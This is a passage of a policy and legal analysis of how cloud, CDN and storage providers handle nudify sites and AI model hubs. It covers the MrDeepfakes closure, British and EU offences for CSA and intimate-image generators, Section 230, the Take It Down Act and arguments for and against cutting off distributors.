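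### What the providers have done

ISD wrote that nothing suggested the infrastructure companies knew their services were supporting these tools. They may not have known about individual sites, since ISD doesn't report sending anyone its list, but it is hard to believe they didn't know they were serving sites of this kind. The Christian Post's *Apple, Roblox, LinkedIn* reported that the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had publicly criticised Cloudflare in 2024 for serving sites that host deepfake pornography tools. Lakatos and Mantzarlis named Amazon and Cloudflare the next year. Months later, Indicator found that five of ten leading sites were still using Cloudflare, according to BuiltWith, a service that records which technologies websites use.

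Amazon has faced the most precise questions, from US senator Jon Ossoff. In *Letter to Amazon re Nudify Apps*, Ossoff (2026) asked how many such apps Amazon had found through its own checks, how many reports it had received in the past year, and how many apps it had acted against. He set a deadline of May 1, 2026. If Amazon replied, neither the company nor Ossoff appears to have published the answer. His questions are the right ones, because AWS says it acts on reports and only numbers would show how often it does. Ossoff's office announced similar inquiries to Apple, Google, Meta and X, but not to Cloudflare or Vercel.

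Vercel expressly bans non-consensual intimate imagery, including deepfakes, yet it served 28 of the nudify sites ISD studied. Its problem is therefore mostly enforcement. If a site advertises undressing, an employee could see what it is for within a minute of opening the home page. ISD quotes no comment from Vercel or Cloudflare, and neither company appears to have publicly explained how it treats nudify sites.

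Cloudflare forwards complaints to a site's operator and expects them to include the content's URL. This process works poorly for nudify sites, which send each picture to the user who ordered it. The woman in the picture may never see it, and even if she does, it may have no public URL to report. She would have to complain about the tool, and Cloudflare would forward her complaint to the person selling the tool.

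Deferring to legal process doesn't help her much either. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites, and none was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest was registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of service specified Estonian law. Legal action does sometimes work. San Francisco's City Attorney announced in a June 2025 press release, which Ding and colleagues cite, that the office had shut down ten sites. That helps, but ISD found 181 sites nine months later.

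There is very little public evidence that infrastructure companies have removed nudify sites. Lakatos and Mantzarlis wrote that some sites had closed but that the overall business had adapted. Traffic to the ten leading sites in Indicator's follow-up rose 4% in six months, and monthly traffic to one of the best known was more than double its earlier average. Any removals in that period evidently did not shrink the market.

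No published study follows a nudify site from a termination to its next provider. The closest evidence comes from Telegram, the messaging service, where automated accounts called bots also make fake nudes. ISD found bots whose descriptions linked to backup bots or the operator's website in case Telegram removed the original. Operators who prepare for that have probably also considered what to do if Cloudflare drops their sites.

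Researchers could test this at fairly low cost by sending each provider a list of sites that openly advertise undressing, repeating the DNS survey a month later, and recording which sites had gone, which had moved and where.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

One prominent site, MrDeepfakes, did close, and its operator attributed the closure to losing a provider. The site distributed finished videos, usually with a celebrity's face on a pornographic performer's body, and had a forum where people bought and sold custom ones. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) cites researchers who counted about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people on the site in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views.

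MrDeepfakes owed much of its growth to an earlier removal. According to Ding and colleagues, Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, which had over 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018, and many members then moved to MrDeepfakes.

A shutdown notice replaced the Mr. Deepfakes home page on May 4, 2025, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. (Ding and colleagues date the closure to May 6.) The notice read in part, "A critical service provider has terminated service permanently." According to the notice, data loss had made it impossible to continue, and the site would not relaunch. The provider was not named. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that nobody outside knew which company had acted or why, and no company seems to have claimed responsibility since.

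If the notice was accurate, the provider was probably a hosting or storage company, not Cloudflare in its usual role, because the site lost data. A company that only relays traffic or absorbs DDoS attacks can't destroy a site's only copy of its videos. The operator must also have had no usable backup, which is surprising for a seven-year-old site with many opponents.

The Online Journalism Awards' *Bellingcat* page, which presents the investigative group as a finalist, gives a competing account. It credits Bellingcat with exposing a key figure behind the site and says the site closed after the group approached him for comment. An operator who feared exposure would have had a motive to blame an anonymous supplier. The House of Representatives had also passed the Take It Down Act the week before the site closed, following the Senate's approval earlier in the year, and the bill was awaiting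 President Trump's signature. These explanations could all be partly true, and the order of events does not establish what caused the closure.

Ding and colleagues use the closure of MrDeepfakes to show that infrastructure companies can affect the distribution of these images. That is fair as long as readers know that the evidence is one unsigned notice from someone with reasons to mislead. The closure was also not a test of nudify sites, which don't need the archive and community that MrDeepfakes depended on. By late 2025, Indicator counted the closure as progress against the spread of fake nudes but found them as easy to make as before.

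### Few providers, and quick moves between them

Cloudflare and Vercel together serve roughly three-quarters of the sites in ISD's survey, so ISD concluded that a handful of decisions could disrupt a large part of the market. But the sites use standard, modern web software, which their operators can quickly install with another provider. ISD therefore thinks lasting enforcement would need several providers to act together.

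ISD's list of influential providers is somewhat too broad. It includes Google partly because 93 sites use Google Tag Manager, which manages the scripts that track visitors. Without it, operators would know less about their visitors, but their sites would stay online. Namecheap, the registrar for 65 of the domains, could do more by suspending the names. Vercel could take a site's pages down until the operator hosted them elsewhere, while a site dropped by Cloudflare would stay reachable until somebody attacked it.

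How much a termination achieves depends mainly on what the next provider does. Suppose that an operator needs two days to move:

- If the new provider never acts, the site is offline for 2 days in the year, or about 0.5% of the time.
- If every new provider drops the site after a week, it is offline for 2 days in every 9, or about 22% of the time.

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how ISD's two conclusions can both be true. Cloudflare could disrupt more sites in one day than anyone else, and most of them might be back by the end of the week. Kiwi Farms went offline for long periods only after its replacement suppliers also refused to serve it.

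Providers would have to coordinate against operators as well as individual sites. ISD examined 28 sites closely and found at least 12 groups of domains with matching icons, a sign that the same people ran them. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) had already traced four large sites to one loosely connected network. If a provider drops one domain, the operator can send customers to another that is already running.

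Providers can find these groups more easily than researchers can. Registration records hid the owner of 144 of ISD's 181 domains, but a provider can compare its customers' logins and payment details. ISD also treated ten domains at one Vercel address as related. A shared address is weak evidence, because hosting companies often put unrelated customers on the same one, but Vercel could check whether the ten domains belonged to one account.

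When several companies refuse the same customer, nobody in particular is responsible for the result. That was a serious objection in the cases of 8chan and Kiwi Farms, but it is weaker here because providers would only need to agree on a short rule, such as refusing any site that offers to make nudes from photographs without verifying consent, and give operators a way to appeal. They would not need to judge a community by its pattern of speech or predict violence. The European Union banned nudification apps starting December 2, 2026, so such a rule would largely follow the law there.

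### Why a nudify site is different from a model hub

| | Nudify site | Model hub |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Making sexual images from photographs | Sharing models for almost any use |
| Lawful use | People who upload their own picture or have consent; share unknown | Most of what a large hub holds |
| What termination takes offline | One tool, often one of several with the same owner | Up to millions of unrelated files |
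| Rebuilding | Reinstall the pages and connect them to a model | Copy the whole collection, up to many petabytes |
| After it closes | It makes no more images | Files that users downloaded still work |

ISD found that the sites openly advertise their purpose, with phrases such as undressing "any woman" or "ex-girlfriends". Nobody has measured how many customers upload only photographs of themselves, and the sites don't check. Even if a fair number do, they lose little when a provider terminates a site, because they can use an ordinary image editor or another model. A researcher who loses access to Hugging Face, by contrast, may lose work that exists nowhere else.

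A nudify site is also far easier to rebuild than a model hub, so a provider achieves less by dropping it, which weakens the case for termination. A hub might never recover from losing its storage, but cutting it off would also do more damage to bystanders than dropping a nudify site would.

Even so, a short interruption may prevent more harm at a nudify site than at a hub. Nudify sites mainly offer convenience, and many of their targets are teenagers. Ossoff's letter cites a survey in which 16% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they knew someone who had been the target of a deepfake image as a minor. A pupil who finds the site down has no saved copy of the model to use. He may try the next site in the search results, but ISD estimated that about half of the visits to the ten busiest sites came from people who went straight to the address, and those visitors would have to find the new address.

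Experienced users would lose less. ISD describes people on 4chan who follow written guides, download open models and make the images on their own computers, where no provider can see them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the same forum, concludes that models from hosting platforms play an important part in this. These platforms may also supply the commercial sites. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), a paper by Ding and Suresh, counts more than 200 dedicated nudify tools built on open-source models.

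If providers cut off the hubs, they would not quickly stop nudify sites, because a running site already has its model. Providers would also be guessing that it would work at all, since nobody outside these businesses knows which models most of them use. If researchers traced a popular nudify site to a particular file, the hub could delete that file, and new sites would have to find it elsewhere.

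The line between nudify sites and ordinary tools is less clear than it looks in the table. ISD's sample included clothes-changing tools, which the fashion industry also uses. The tenth site in Offlimits' test sold general photo editing, such as removing backgrounds. It returned an error when the tester asked for a nude, but it put the person in lingerie or a bikini when asked. If providers refused every site that advertises undressing, some operators would presumably rename their product a clothes changer and keep the same model. A provider would then have to test what the tool does, or ask the operator to block sexual edits and end service only if the operator refused.

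## When the model file itself is illegal

Content neutrality covers only lawful content, so a neutral provider has to stop carrying anything a legislature newly bans. For years this hardly affected models. British law, for example, banned AI-generated CSAM but not the model files people used to make it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes some model files illegal in themselves.

### The British offence

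The Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator" (CSA is child sexual abuse). The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A generator is any "thing" made or adapted for creating CSAM or for "facilitating" its creation. "Thing" includes programs, services and "information in electronic form", so the definition covers weight files, even small ones such as LoRAs. Without an exemption, a storage company could commit the possession offence just by having the file on its servers.

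According to a government factsheet, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 is aimed at offenders who further train an ordinary image model on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports CSAM, came across a web page linking to models of 128 named victims.

An ordinary image model that somebody misuses is not a generator, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. The government says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but a court would apply the words of the Act, in which "facilitating" is broad. A LoRA that reproduces a child actor's face is probably a generator if the uploader trained it for use with a pornographic model, but not if the uploader wanted fan art, although the two files could be almost identical.

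The offence also differs within the UK. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it covers models for making obscene drawings of children as well as realistic images, while in Scotland it covers only models for making photographs or images that look like photographs.

On August 25, 2026, the official text still marked all three versions as not in force. The Act's commencement section lets British ministers choose the starting date for England and Wales, while the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities choose their own. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF, says that only some parts of the Act took effect on June 29. More parts have followed in stages, so a provider would need to check whether the August text is still current.

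### Conduit, caching and hosting

The Act exempts "internet service providers" in three situations. It defines the term widely enough to include hubs, storage companies and CDNs as well as broadband companies. Whether a company is exempt depends on what it was doing with the file.

| | Conduit | Caching | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Passing data along a network | Keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery | Storing a customer's files |
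| Typical company | Broadband company | CDN | Storage company or hub |
| Main condition | Does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or change its contents | Does not change the file | Did not know what the file was when the customer supplied it |
| When it must remove the file | No such duty in the exemption | When it learns that the source has removed or blocked the file, or that a court or authority has ordered removal | When it learns what the file is |

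The European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets out when online companies are liable for other people's illegal content, uses the same three categories. Its introductory text lists CDNs as an example of caching and cloud storage as one of hosting. DNS services can count as conduits.

The last row shows the important difference for a CDN. If a storage company learns from a message that a particular LoRA is a CSA image-generator, it must act. The same message does not end a CDN's exemption. The CDN has to delete its copies only once the hub has taken the file down or a court or authority has ordered its removal.

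This is close to Cloudflare's policy of leaving judgments about cached content to hosts and courts, so that policy has some basis in law. But nothing in the Act prevents a CDN from blocking a generator after the first credible complaint. The caching exemption applies only if the copies are temporary and exist "solely" to make delivery more efficient. A CDN that keeps files indefinitely, or holds the only copy, would be hosting them.

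An inference provider is in a weaker position. A company in OctoML's role stores its customers' models, but it also runs them, and none of the exemptions mentions generating an image. It could still defend itself by proving that it did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that the model was a generator. According to *Online Safety*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the government could also extend existing duties under the Online Safety Act to providers of "AI services".

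### What a storage company must do

Take again the hub with a million lawful files and one image model that somebody has tuned to produce CSAM.

Until the company learns what the file is, it can keep storing the hub's files without examining them. The exemption protects the company as long as it did not know what the file was when the hub uploaded it.

Under the Act, a company loses the general defence if it had "cause to suspect" that the file was a generator, but it loses the hosting exemption only when it knows. An emailed complaint that the hub is full of child abuse models gives the company reason to suspect something without identifying any file, while one that includes the file's address and a copy of the seller's description probably gives it knowledge.

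Many complaints will be somewhere in between. The company could ask the hub, read the model's page or check any training captions inside the file. It should not test the model by generating a sample image, because making the image is already a crime. The Act has a defence for people who handle generators in order to detect crime, and the factsheet describes a separate power to authorise organisations to test them. Neither is a good reason for a storage company's ordinary abuse team to try generating images. Ignoring a detailed complaint would also be risky, because English courts can treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge.

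Once the company knows, it must "promptly" remove the file or disable access to it. The Act sets no deadline in hours. Disabling access is enough, so the company could lock the file and hold it for the police.

A storage provider can easily remove an illegal model if the hub stores each model as one object. Hugging Face instead splits files into blocks that different models can share, so Amazon would depend on Hugging Face to block the repository. If Hugging Face refused, Amazon could end up taking the whole site offline to comply with a law about one file.

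If someone uploads a banned file again, a storage company that has kept the file's hash and checks new uploads against it may know immediately what the file is. If so, it could not claim that it was unaware at the time of upload. The exemption does not require companies to keep a list of hashes, so it slightly favours those that keep fewer records.

Company managers have a personal reason to decide quickly, because a director or manager is also guilty if the company commits the offence with that person's "consent or connivance". The Act has no penalty for deleting a lawful model by mistake. A storage company that is unsure will therefore usually delete the file, and its contract will usually allow that.

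Hubs may also have reporting duties. dig.watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety* describes new rules that require certain services to report child abuse content to the UK's National Crime Agency. The rules apply to "user-to-user" services, where people can see what others upload, which describes a hub better than the company storing its files. It is less clear whether a model file, which consists of numbers, counts as child abuse content.

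The Act also makes it an offence to run or help maintain an internet service "with the intention of facilitating" child sexual abuse, with a maximum of ten years in prison. This offence was also not yet in force in late August. A CDN helps maintain its customers' sites, but the offence requires intention, not just indifference. A provider that keeps serving a badly run hub because it serves everyone would not be guilty on that ground alone.

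### Tools for making fake nudes

The second British offence has applied since June 29, 2026. Section 99 of the Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating "purported intimate images", which are fakes that look like intimate photographs or films of a real person. The maximum sentence is three years. Possessing such a tool is not an offence, and the exemptions for providers are the same as for the first offence.

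A tool meets the purpose test for this offence if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier meant it for that use. This test helps in judging the LoRAs that users moved to Hugging Face. A file advertised with nude pictures of an actress would probably qualify, and so might one with an innocent description in a folder of models for sexual poses. A file called "Test model" with no description provides very little evidence of the supplier's purpose.

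A supplier has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. A nudify site could try to verify consent before generating each image. Someone who publishes a weight file cannot check anything after the download, so the defence suits services much better than files. It is unclear how much checking is enough. The Home Office published its non-binding guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on October 15.

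The European Union instead amended its AI Act. The resulting ban, which has applied since December 2, 2026, also covers systems that make CSAM. The Act distinguishes an AI system from a model, which needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A nudify site is plainly a system, but a LoRA posted for download probably is not, so the ban affects the site that runs the file more directly than the hub that shares it. National laws may still make the file illegal.

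The ban makes it much easier to show that a nudify site is illegal, but it does not make Vercel or Cloudflare responsible for every such site they serve, because the AI Act leaves the Digital Services Act's liability rules in place. A useful notice to a hosting company includes the exact location of the material and the reasons it is unlawful. If a careful company could recognise the problem without detailed legal analysis, the notice counts as giving it knowledge, and it must act quickly to stay protected from liability.

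A site that offers to undress "any woman" should easily pass that test. If Vercel hosts its pages, a precise notice about them obliges Vercel to act. If Cloudflare only caches the pages, it can wait for the source to remove them or for an order.

The Digital Services Act also puts some limits on overreaction. It bars governments from imposing a general duty on providers to monitor what they store, and a host that removes content as illegal or against its terms must normally give the affected customer specific reasons. The British exemptions do not require hosts to give reasons, and neither Parler nor 8chan had a legal right to an explanation.

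### Section 230 and the Take It Down Act

American law leaves providers more freedom. Under Section 230, courts generally cannot treat a provider as the publisher of information that somebody else supplied. The law also protects providers that restrict objectionable material in good faith, the defence that came up in Parler's lawsuit. A storage company can therefore usually keep or delete a lawful but unpleasant model without being liable.

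The protection has exceptions, including federal criminal law, intellectual property and some claims about sex trafficking. Two of them matter most for models.

A provider that knowingly distributes CSAM can face federal prosecution, and one that learns of apparent CSAM must report it. It is much less clear whether these rules cover a model tuned to produce CSAM. The federal definition of a "visual depiction" includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", and a prosecutor could argue that a weight file fits those words. The obvious reply is that a model, unlike a photograph file, contains no image until somebody gives it a prompt. No leading court decision settles the question.

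The other involves likeness. Many American states let people sue over commercial use of their name or face. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether such claims can fall under Section 230's exception for intellectual property. The court covering Pennsylvania held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that they can, but the court covering California had limited the exception to federal intellectual property law in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007). An actress suing a storage company over a LoRA of her might therefore get further in Pennsylvania than in California, but she would still have to show that the company itself had misused her likeness.

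Section 230 also gives less protection to a company that runs the model. It protects companies from liability for information "provided by another", and a company whose machines generate the picture has arguably helped to create it.

The Take It Down Act applies to images, not models. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A weight file does not depict anybody, so a hub could satisfy a request by deleting a LoRA's nude sample images and leaving the LoRA itself online. The same deletion could satisfy Vercel's rule on deepfakes.

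The removal duty falls mainly on sites that give the public a forum for user-generated content, such as Civitai. It probably doesn't cover a storage company or CDN that serves businesses, and the Act expressly excludes broadband companies. So the Act gives Amazon or Cloudflare no new duty to drop a hub, although a hub that ignored removal requests would be a less attractive customer.

### Knowing that customers break the law

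This leaves open what happens when a provider keeps serving a customer after many warnings. The US Supreme Court considered that question for copyright in *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, large numbers of notices that people were using its subscribers' accounts to share pirated music, and argued that Cox should have cut off repeat offenders. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion in 2019.

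The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. A company is not liable for its customers' infringement merely because it provides a general service and knows that some of them will misuse it. It is liable only if it intended the infringement, meaning that it encouraged customers to infringe or offered a service tailored to infringement.

Suppose a developer complains repeatedly that a hub carries stolen copies of its model. Before the ruling, the hub's storage company might have ended service for fear of a verdict like the one against Cox. Now the storage company should not be liable for the hub's infringement merely because it knows about it, and ordinary storage is not a service tailored to piracy.

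The storage company still has reasons to act on individual complaints. American copyright law separately protects hosts that remove infringing files after proper notice and have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority's rule leaves providers little reason to seek that protection. She has a point, but a cautious company will probably keep its takedown system anyway, because it costs little compared with a lawsuit.

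*Cox* concerns copyright, so it offers no defence to a provider that knowingly stores CSAM. It also gives a hub no right to service. A provider can still drop a hub over copyright complaints, but it can less easily claim that the law required it to.

### The models that remain lawful

The table applies these rules to the weight files themselves. Running a file or publishing pictures made with it can be illegal even where sharing the file is legal.

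| File | England and Wales | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model tuned for CSAM | Illegal once the offence is in force | Depends on national law | Unsettled |
| LoRA advertised for nudes of an actress | Probably illegal to supply | File probably outside the new ban | No federal ban; she may have a claim over her likeness |
| LoRA advertised only for ordinary portraits of her | Depends on the circumstances | Outside the new ban; her other rights vary by country | No federal ban; she may have a claim over her likeness |
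| Model for erotic pictures of imaginary adults | Outside both offences | Outside the new ban | Generally lawful |
| Chat model that no longer refuses dangerous requests | Outside both offences | Outside the new ban | No federal ban on sharing it |

The models in the last two rows are the clearest examples of ones a neutral provider would keep. A company can still remove them under its terms, but it cannot cite any of these laws as the reason. The chat model is the most important example because it might help someone do more damage than any LoRA, yet these laws deal with sexual images and copyright and do not cover it.

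A file that is illegal in only one country is harder for a neutral provider to handle. A hub can refuse downloads from British IP addresses and keep serving everyone else, and a CDN can do much the same for a single URL. A storage company can't do this as easily, because deleting its copy removes the file worldwide. For an actress's LoRA, it could ask the hub to block British visitors and delete the file only if the hub refused. This request would follow Cloudflare's general practice of limiting the effect of foreign court orders to one country. The Act requires a host to disable access but does not specify whether blocking only British users would be enough.

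## Arguments for and against cutting off a model distributor

For many models, the law leaves providers to decide whether to cut off a distributor. The main theories of how they should decide predate this problem. Lawyers, campaigners and executives developed them mostly between 2018 and 2022, with forums, social networks and news sites in mind, and only some of their arguments apply easily to a site that hosts model weights.

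### Acting only on a legal order

The EFF and more than 50 other rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Tor Project, signed the statement *Protect the Stack*. The "stack" is the set of layered services that a website depends on. The signatories want infrastructure companies to leave content alone, with "rare exceptions", and think governments should rarely require them to intervene. Their position goes further than that of Cloudflare, which follows legal orders for most of its services.

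Opponents' best argument is that a cutoff affects people who have never dealt with the provider. A platform that deletes a post can leave a notice in its place, but a storage company usually can't. If a model disappears from Civitai, a user can't easily tell whether the uploader, Civitai or Cloudflare removed it. Uploaders are also in effect bound by the terms of every company between them and the user, including companies they have never heard of.

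The signatories are less convincing when they write that AWS can deny service only to a whole site or account. That is closer to the truth for Hugging Face, where models share storage blocks, than for a hub that stores each model as one object.

The obvious objection to waiting for a legal order is that one may never come. That was a serious problem with Kiwi Farms. Open models are different, because the American government has considered restricting them and so far has chosen not to. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* notes that an executive order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that in the same month the Trump administration held off adding DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, to an export blacklist called the Entity List, although an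 interagency panel had approved the listing. By October the administration had still not listed any Chinese developer over claims of copying American models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

The government chose not to act against DeepSeek's models. A storage company that dropped a hub for carrying them would be overriding that choice, which is harder to justify than acting where the government hasn't made one. But the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, so its choice is poor evidence that the models are safe.

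Even a company that acts only on government orders may have to interpret them. An Entity List designation mainly restricts exports to the listed company. It would not clearly require Amazon to delete DeepSeek weights that Hugging Face already stores on Amazon's servers, but financial sanctions might.

### Duties that depend on the layer

A group of theories gives different companies different duties, depending on where they are in the stack.

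*Remediating Social Media* (Bridy, 2018) starts from the end-to-end principle of network design, under which the middle of the network carries data without regard to what it is, and the people and programs at the edges decide what to do with it. American law long followed the same pattern. It expected network operators to carry all lawful traffic and protected websites that moderate. Bridy thinks this division makes sense because data can defame or harass someone only once it becomes words and images, which happens at the edge.

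A weight file doesn't fit this reasoning neatly, because it produces words or images only when someone runs it. The hub shows only the model's description and samples. By Bridy's logic, the company that runs a model should have the most responsibility, the hub somewhat less, and the storage company very little. When people run models at home, no company runs the model, so the hub is the last company that can make an informed judgment.

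Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, puts hosting companies such as AWS in the same group as broadband companies, domain-name services and CDNs. He thinks none of them should discriminate by content or viewpoint, whether the content passes through their systems or is "stored on them". He gives three reasons, using CDNs and attack protection as his example:

- Unpopular speakers increasingly need these services.
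- Withdrawing them harms other content on the same site.
- The companies decide without transparency or due process.

In *How to Regulate and Not Regulate Social Media*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Balkin argues that governments should legally require providers to be neutral, while letting them refuse customers who use their services for illegal activities. A company under pressure to drop a lawful customer could then say that it has no choice. This is a good response to the problem in the Cloudflare cases, where the company's promises of neutrality lasted only until the next scandal. The drawback is that no provider could act against a hub that ignored complaints about harmful but lawful files.

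In *A Framework for Moderation*, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues that legality should matter more and discretion less the further down the stack a company is. He says infrastructure companies should normally follow the law, but act as a "backstop" when a platform refuses to do its job.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described a practical approach to Thompson in Stratechery's *Moderation in Infrastructure*. He expects a service to review individual items if it meets at least two of three conditions: it can remove the items, it faces the public, and its content tends to go viral. A model hub clearly meets the first two. Smith thinks the cloud company hosting the service should ask only whether it has a reasonable system of moderation. If a customer says "We don't and we won't", Microsoft would rather not host it.

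This is close to the test AWS applied to Parler, and large hubs can pass it. It lets hubs choose their own rules, so Civitai was free to allow LoRAs of real people, as it did before May 2025. Anyone who thinks that policy was wrong will find the test too weak, but a stronger one would let Microsoft set the hub's rules.

### Closeness and dependence point in opposite directions

Cloudflare is strictest about files it stores, because it is then the company closest to them. The EFF has instead considered whether a customer can manage without the service. In late 2022 it reconsidered its criticism of Cloudflare for dropping Kiwi Farms. The forum had come back with the help of a free bot-detection tool, so the EFF moved CDNs and security services into a category it called "Not really Infra". It put payment processors, certificate authorities and app stores in a more essential group, but did not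 say where storage belongs.

By the EFF's test, storage should count as more essential to a hub than attack protection, because a hub without its files has nothing to offer. The EFF also acknowledged that a CDN can matter more to a company that must send a very large file to many people, as hubs do, and that the classification may depend on the customer's resources. Civitai, which could barely afford its traffic anywhere except Cloudflare, depends on its supplier more than Nvidia's new subsidiary will.

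A storage company's closeness to the files suggests that it should judge content, but the hub's dependence on it suggests that it should be the most reluctant provider to do so. Both arguments can hold if they apply to different decisions. The company would have reason to remove a plainly harmful file, because it is close to that file, but also reason not to end its whole service to the hub, which depends on it.

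Prince and Starzak compared Cloudflare to a fire department only when discussing its protection against attacks, and the comparison doesn't apply to storage. A storage provider can remove a LoRA by deleting it, without relying on a criminal to attack the distributor's site. A storage company is more like a warehouse, which can refuse some goods but should let the owner collect the rest.

The fire department comparison has a weakness even where it applies. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that Sergiy Usatyuk, who was convicted of running a business that sold DDoS attacks, claimed Cloudflare protects such businesses' websites and then profits by protecting their victims. Usatyuk knows the trade, though he has an obvious reason to shift some of the blame. If he is right, Cloudflare looks worse, but letting attackers decide what stays online would still be a bad idea.

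### Speech, tool or both

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so Amazon may drop a model hub whether or not weight files are speech. Whether they are speech would matter if Congress ordered providers to remove open models. It also affects how far the free-speech arguments for neutrality apply to a hub.

An author in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues that model weights are not speech. One early case about source code, heard by a federal appeals court in the late 1990s, involved Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to share an encryption algorithm despite export controls. The early cases gave source code some protection because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The author argues that this reasoning doesn't cover weights because they work "solely as machine-readable instructions".

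The Abundance Institute told the US government in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. The question was still unsettled in April 2026, when Trevino and Nikolich devoted a paper to it, *Securing the Weights* (2026). A lawsuit over a Character.AI chatbot raised the related question of whether the First Amendment protects what a model writes. According to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a trial court refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds and the parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on it.

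Model weights are probably both speech and tools. Researchers publish them to share a result, and other researchers examine them to find out how the model behaves. But most people who download a LoRA just want to make pictures.

If weights are only tools, the case for neutrality is weaker, but two of Balkin's three reasons still hold. Cutting off a hub would still take down other people's files, and those people would still get no hearing. Only his reason about unpopular speakers loses much of its force. A supporter of cutoffs could point out that providers already ban malware, which is also a tool, and hardly anyone objects. That comparison suits a LoRA advertised for fake nudes much better than a chat model, because malware has few uses apart from attacking computers, while most models have many.

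### Dropping customers devoted to harm

Newton and the ADL have made the best-known recent arguments for cutting off customers. Newton wants providers to act early against customers who organise harassment or violence, and the ADL argues that sites devoted to extremism or terrorism can't be expected to moderate themselves.

The ADL's argument would support cutting off a site that offered only LoRAs for making nudes of real women, but neither argument would support cutting off a general hub.

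Mike Masnick replied in Techdirt that nobody can say where the line falls. If a provider should drop a site that is 100% vicious, he asked, what about one that is 99%, 70% or 50%? This is a problem for forums, where the provider has to judge a community. It is less of a problem for models, because uploaders usually have to advertise what a file does if they want people to find it. Even if half of a hub's files were objectionable, the hub could delete just those, so the percentage would matter only if it refused.

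The idea of a site "devoted to harm" is hard to apply to chat models. The users of a hub that carries only models without refusals might include novelists, security researchers and people who are tired of lectures from chatbots, along with a few who want to hurt somebody. The files are the same whoever downloads them, so a provider would have to guess at the mix of users, and neither Newton nor the ADL offers a way to do that.

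### Private choice and concentrated power

Some people think a provider needs no theory to justify cutting off a distributor, because a private company may choose its customers. Thompson rejects the idea that publishing online is "a right that must be guaranteed by 3rd parties", since those parties "have rights of their own". Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payment company Stripe, told him that private groups should stay free to act occasionally as a check on power. The Cato Institute's *Why Government Should Not Regulate Content Moderation* makes the related argument that social media companies have a right to curate.

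The right to curate is a weak basis for a storage company's decision to cut off a distributor, because the company doesn't select or arrange its customers' files and usually says it doesn't look at them. The freedom to refuse a contract is a better basis. On that view, Amazon could drop Hugging Face as long as it kept to their agreement.

Collison himself made much of the counterargument. He reminded Thompson that Americans around 1900 feared private control of railways and telegraphs, and that laws followed requiring many such companies to serve everyone. He also defended private choice only on the condition that companies decide "prudently and independently", and he thought that in January 2021 they had followed one another instead.

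Competition has been the usual answer to worries about private power, since people can start another hub if one hub's rules are too strict. Thompson pointed out that this works only if the new hub can get infrastructure. A small site with small files can choose among hundreds of hosting companies, but a hub with 20 petabytes probably has only a handful of realistic options, and several of those companies sell their own AI models.

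This makes a provider's choice somewhat like a public power, depending on how the provider acts. If Amazon gives a hub six months to leave, the hub can copy its files and the decision is mostly a private one. If Amazon gives only 24 hours' notice, or if several providers refuse the hub in the same week, the providers in effect decide whether the files stay on the public internet. These cases support notice, reasons and an appeal more strongly than they support a duty to keep every customer for ever.

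### Chat models without refusals, and very capable open models

Most of the models that have caused trouble for hubs generate sexual images. The arguments are different for models that people fear could help someone break into computers or build a weapon.

Kimi K3 shows how capable open models have become. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026 and published the weights on Hugging Face on July 27, in a 1.56-terabyte repository. According to ComplexDiscovery, the testing company Artificial Analysis then scored it about three points below the strongest closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models make up 41% of Hugging Face's downloads, so a provider that objected to Chinese models in general would be objecting to a large share of what people download from the hub.

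The most direct statement from providers is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter to policymakers dated July 24, 2026. The signatories of a later version include Amazon, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Vercel, the five companies whose terms mostly do not mention this kind of model. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can take back a released model. But they argue that defenders need models as good as those attackers use, and they ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

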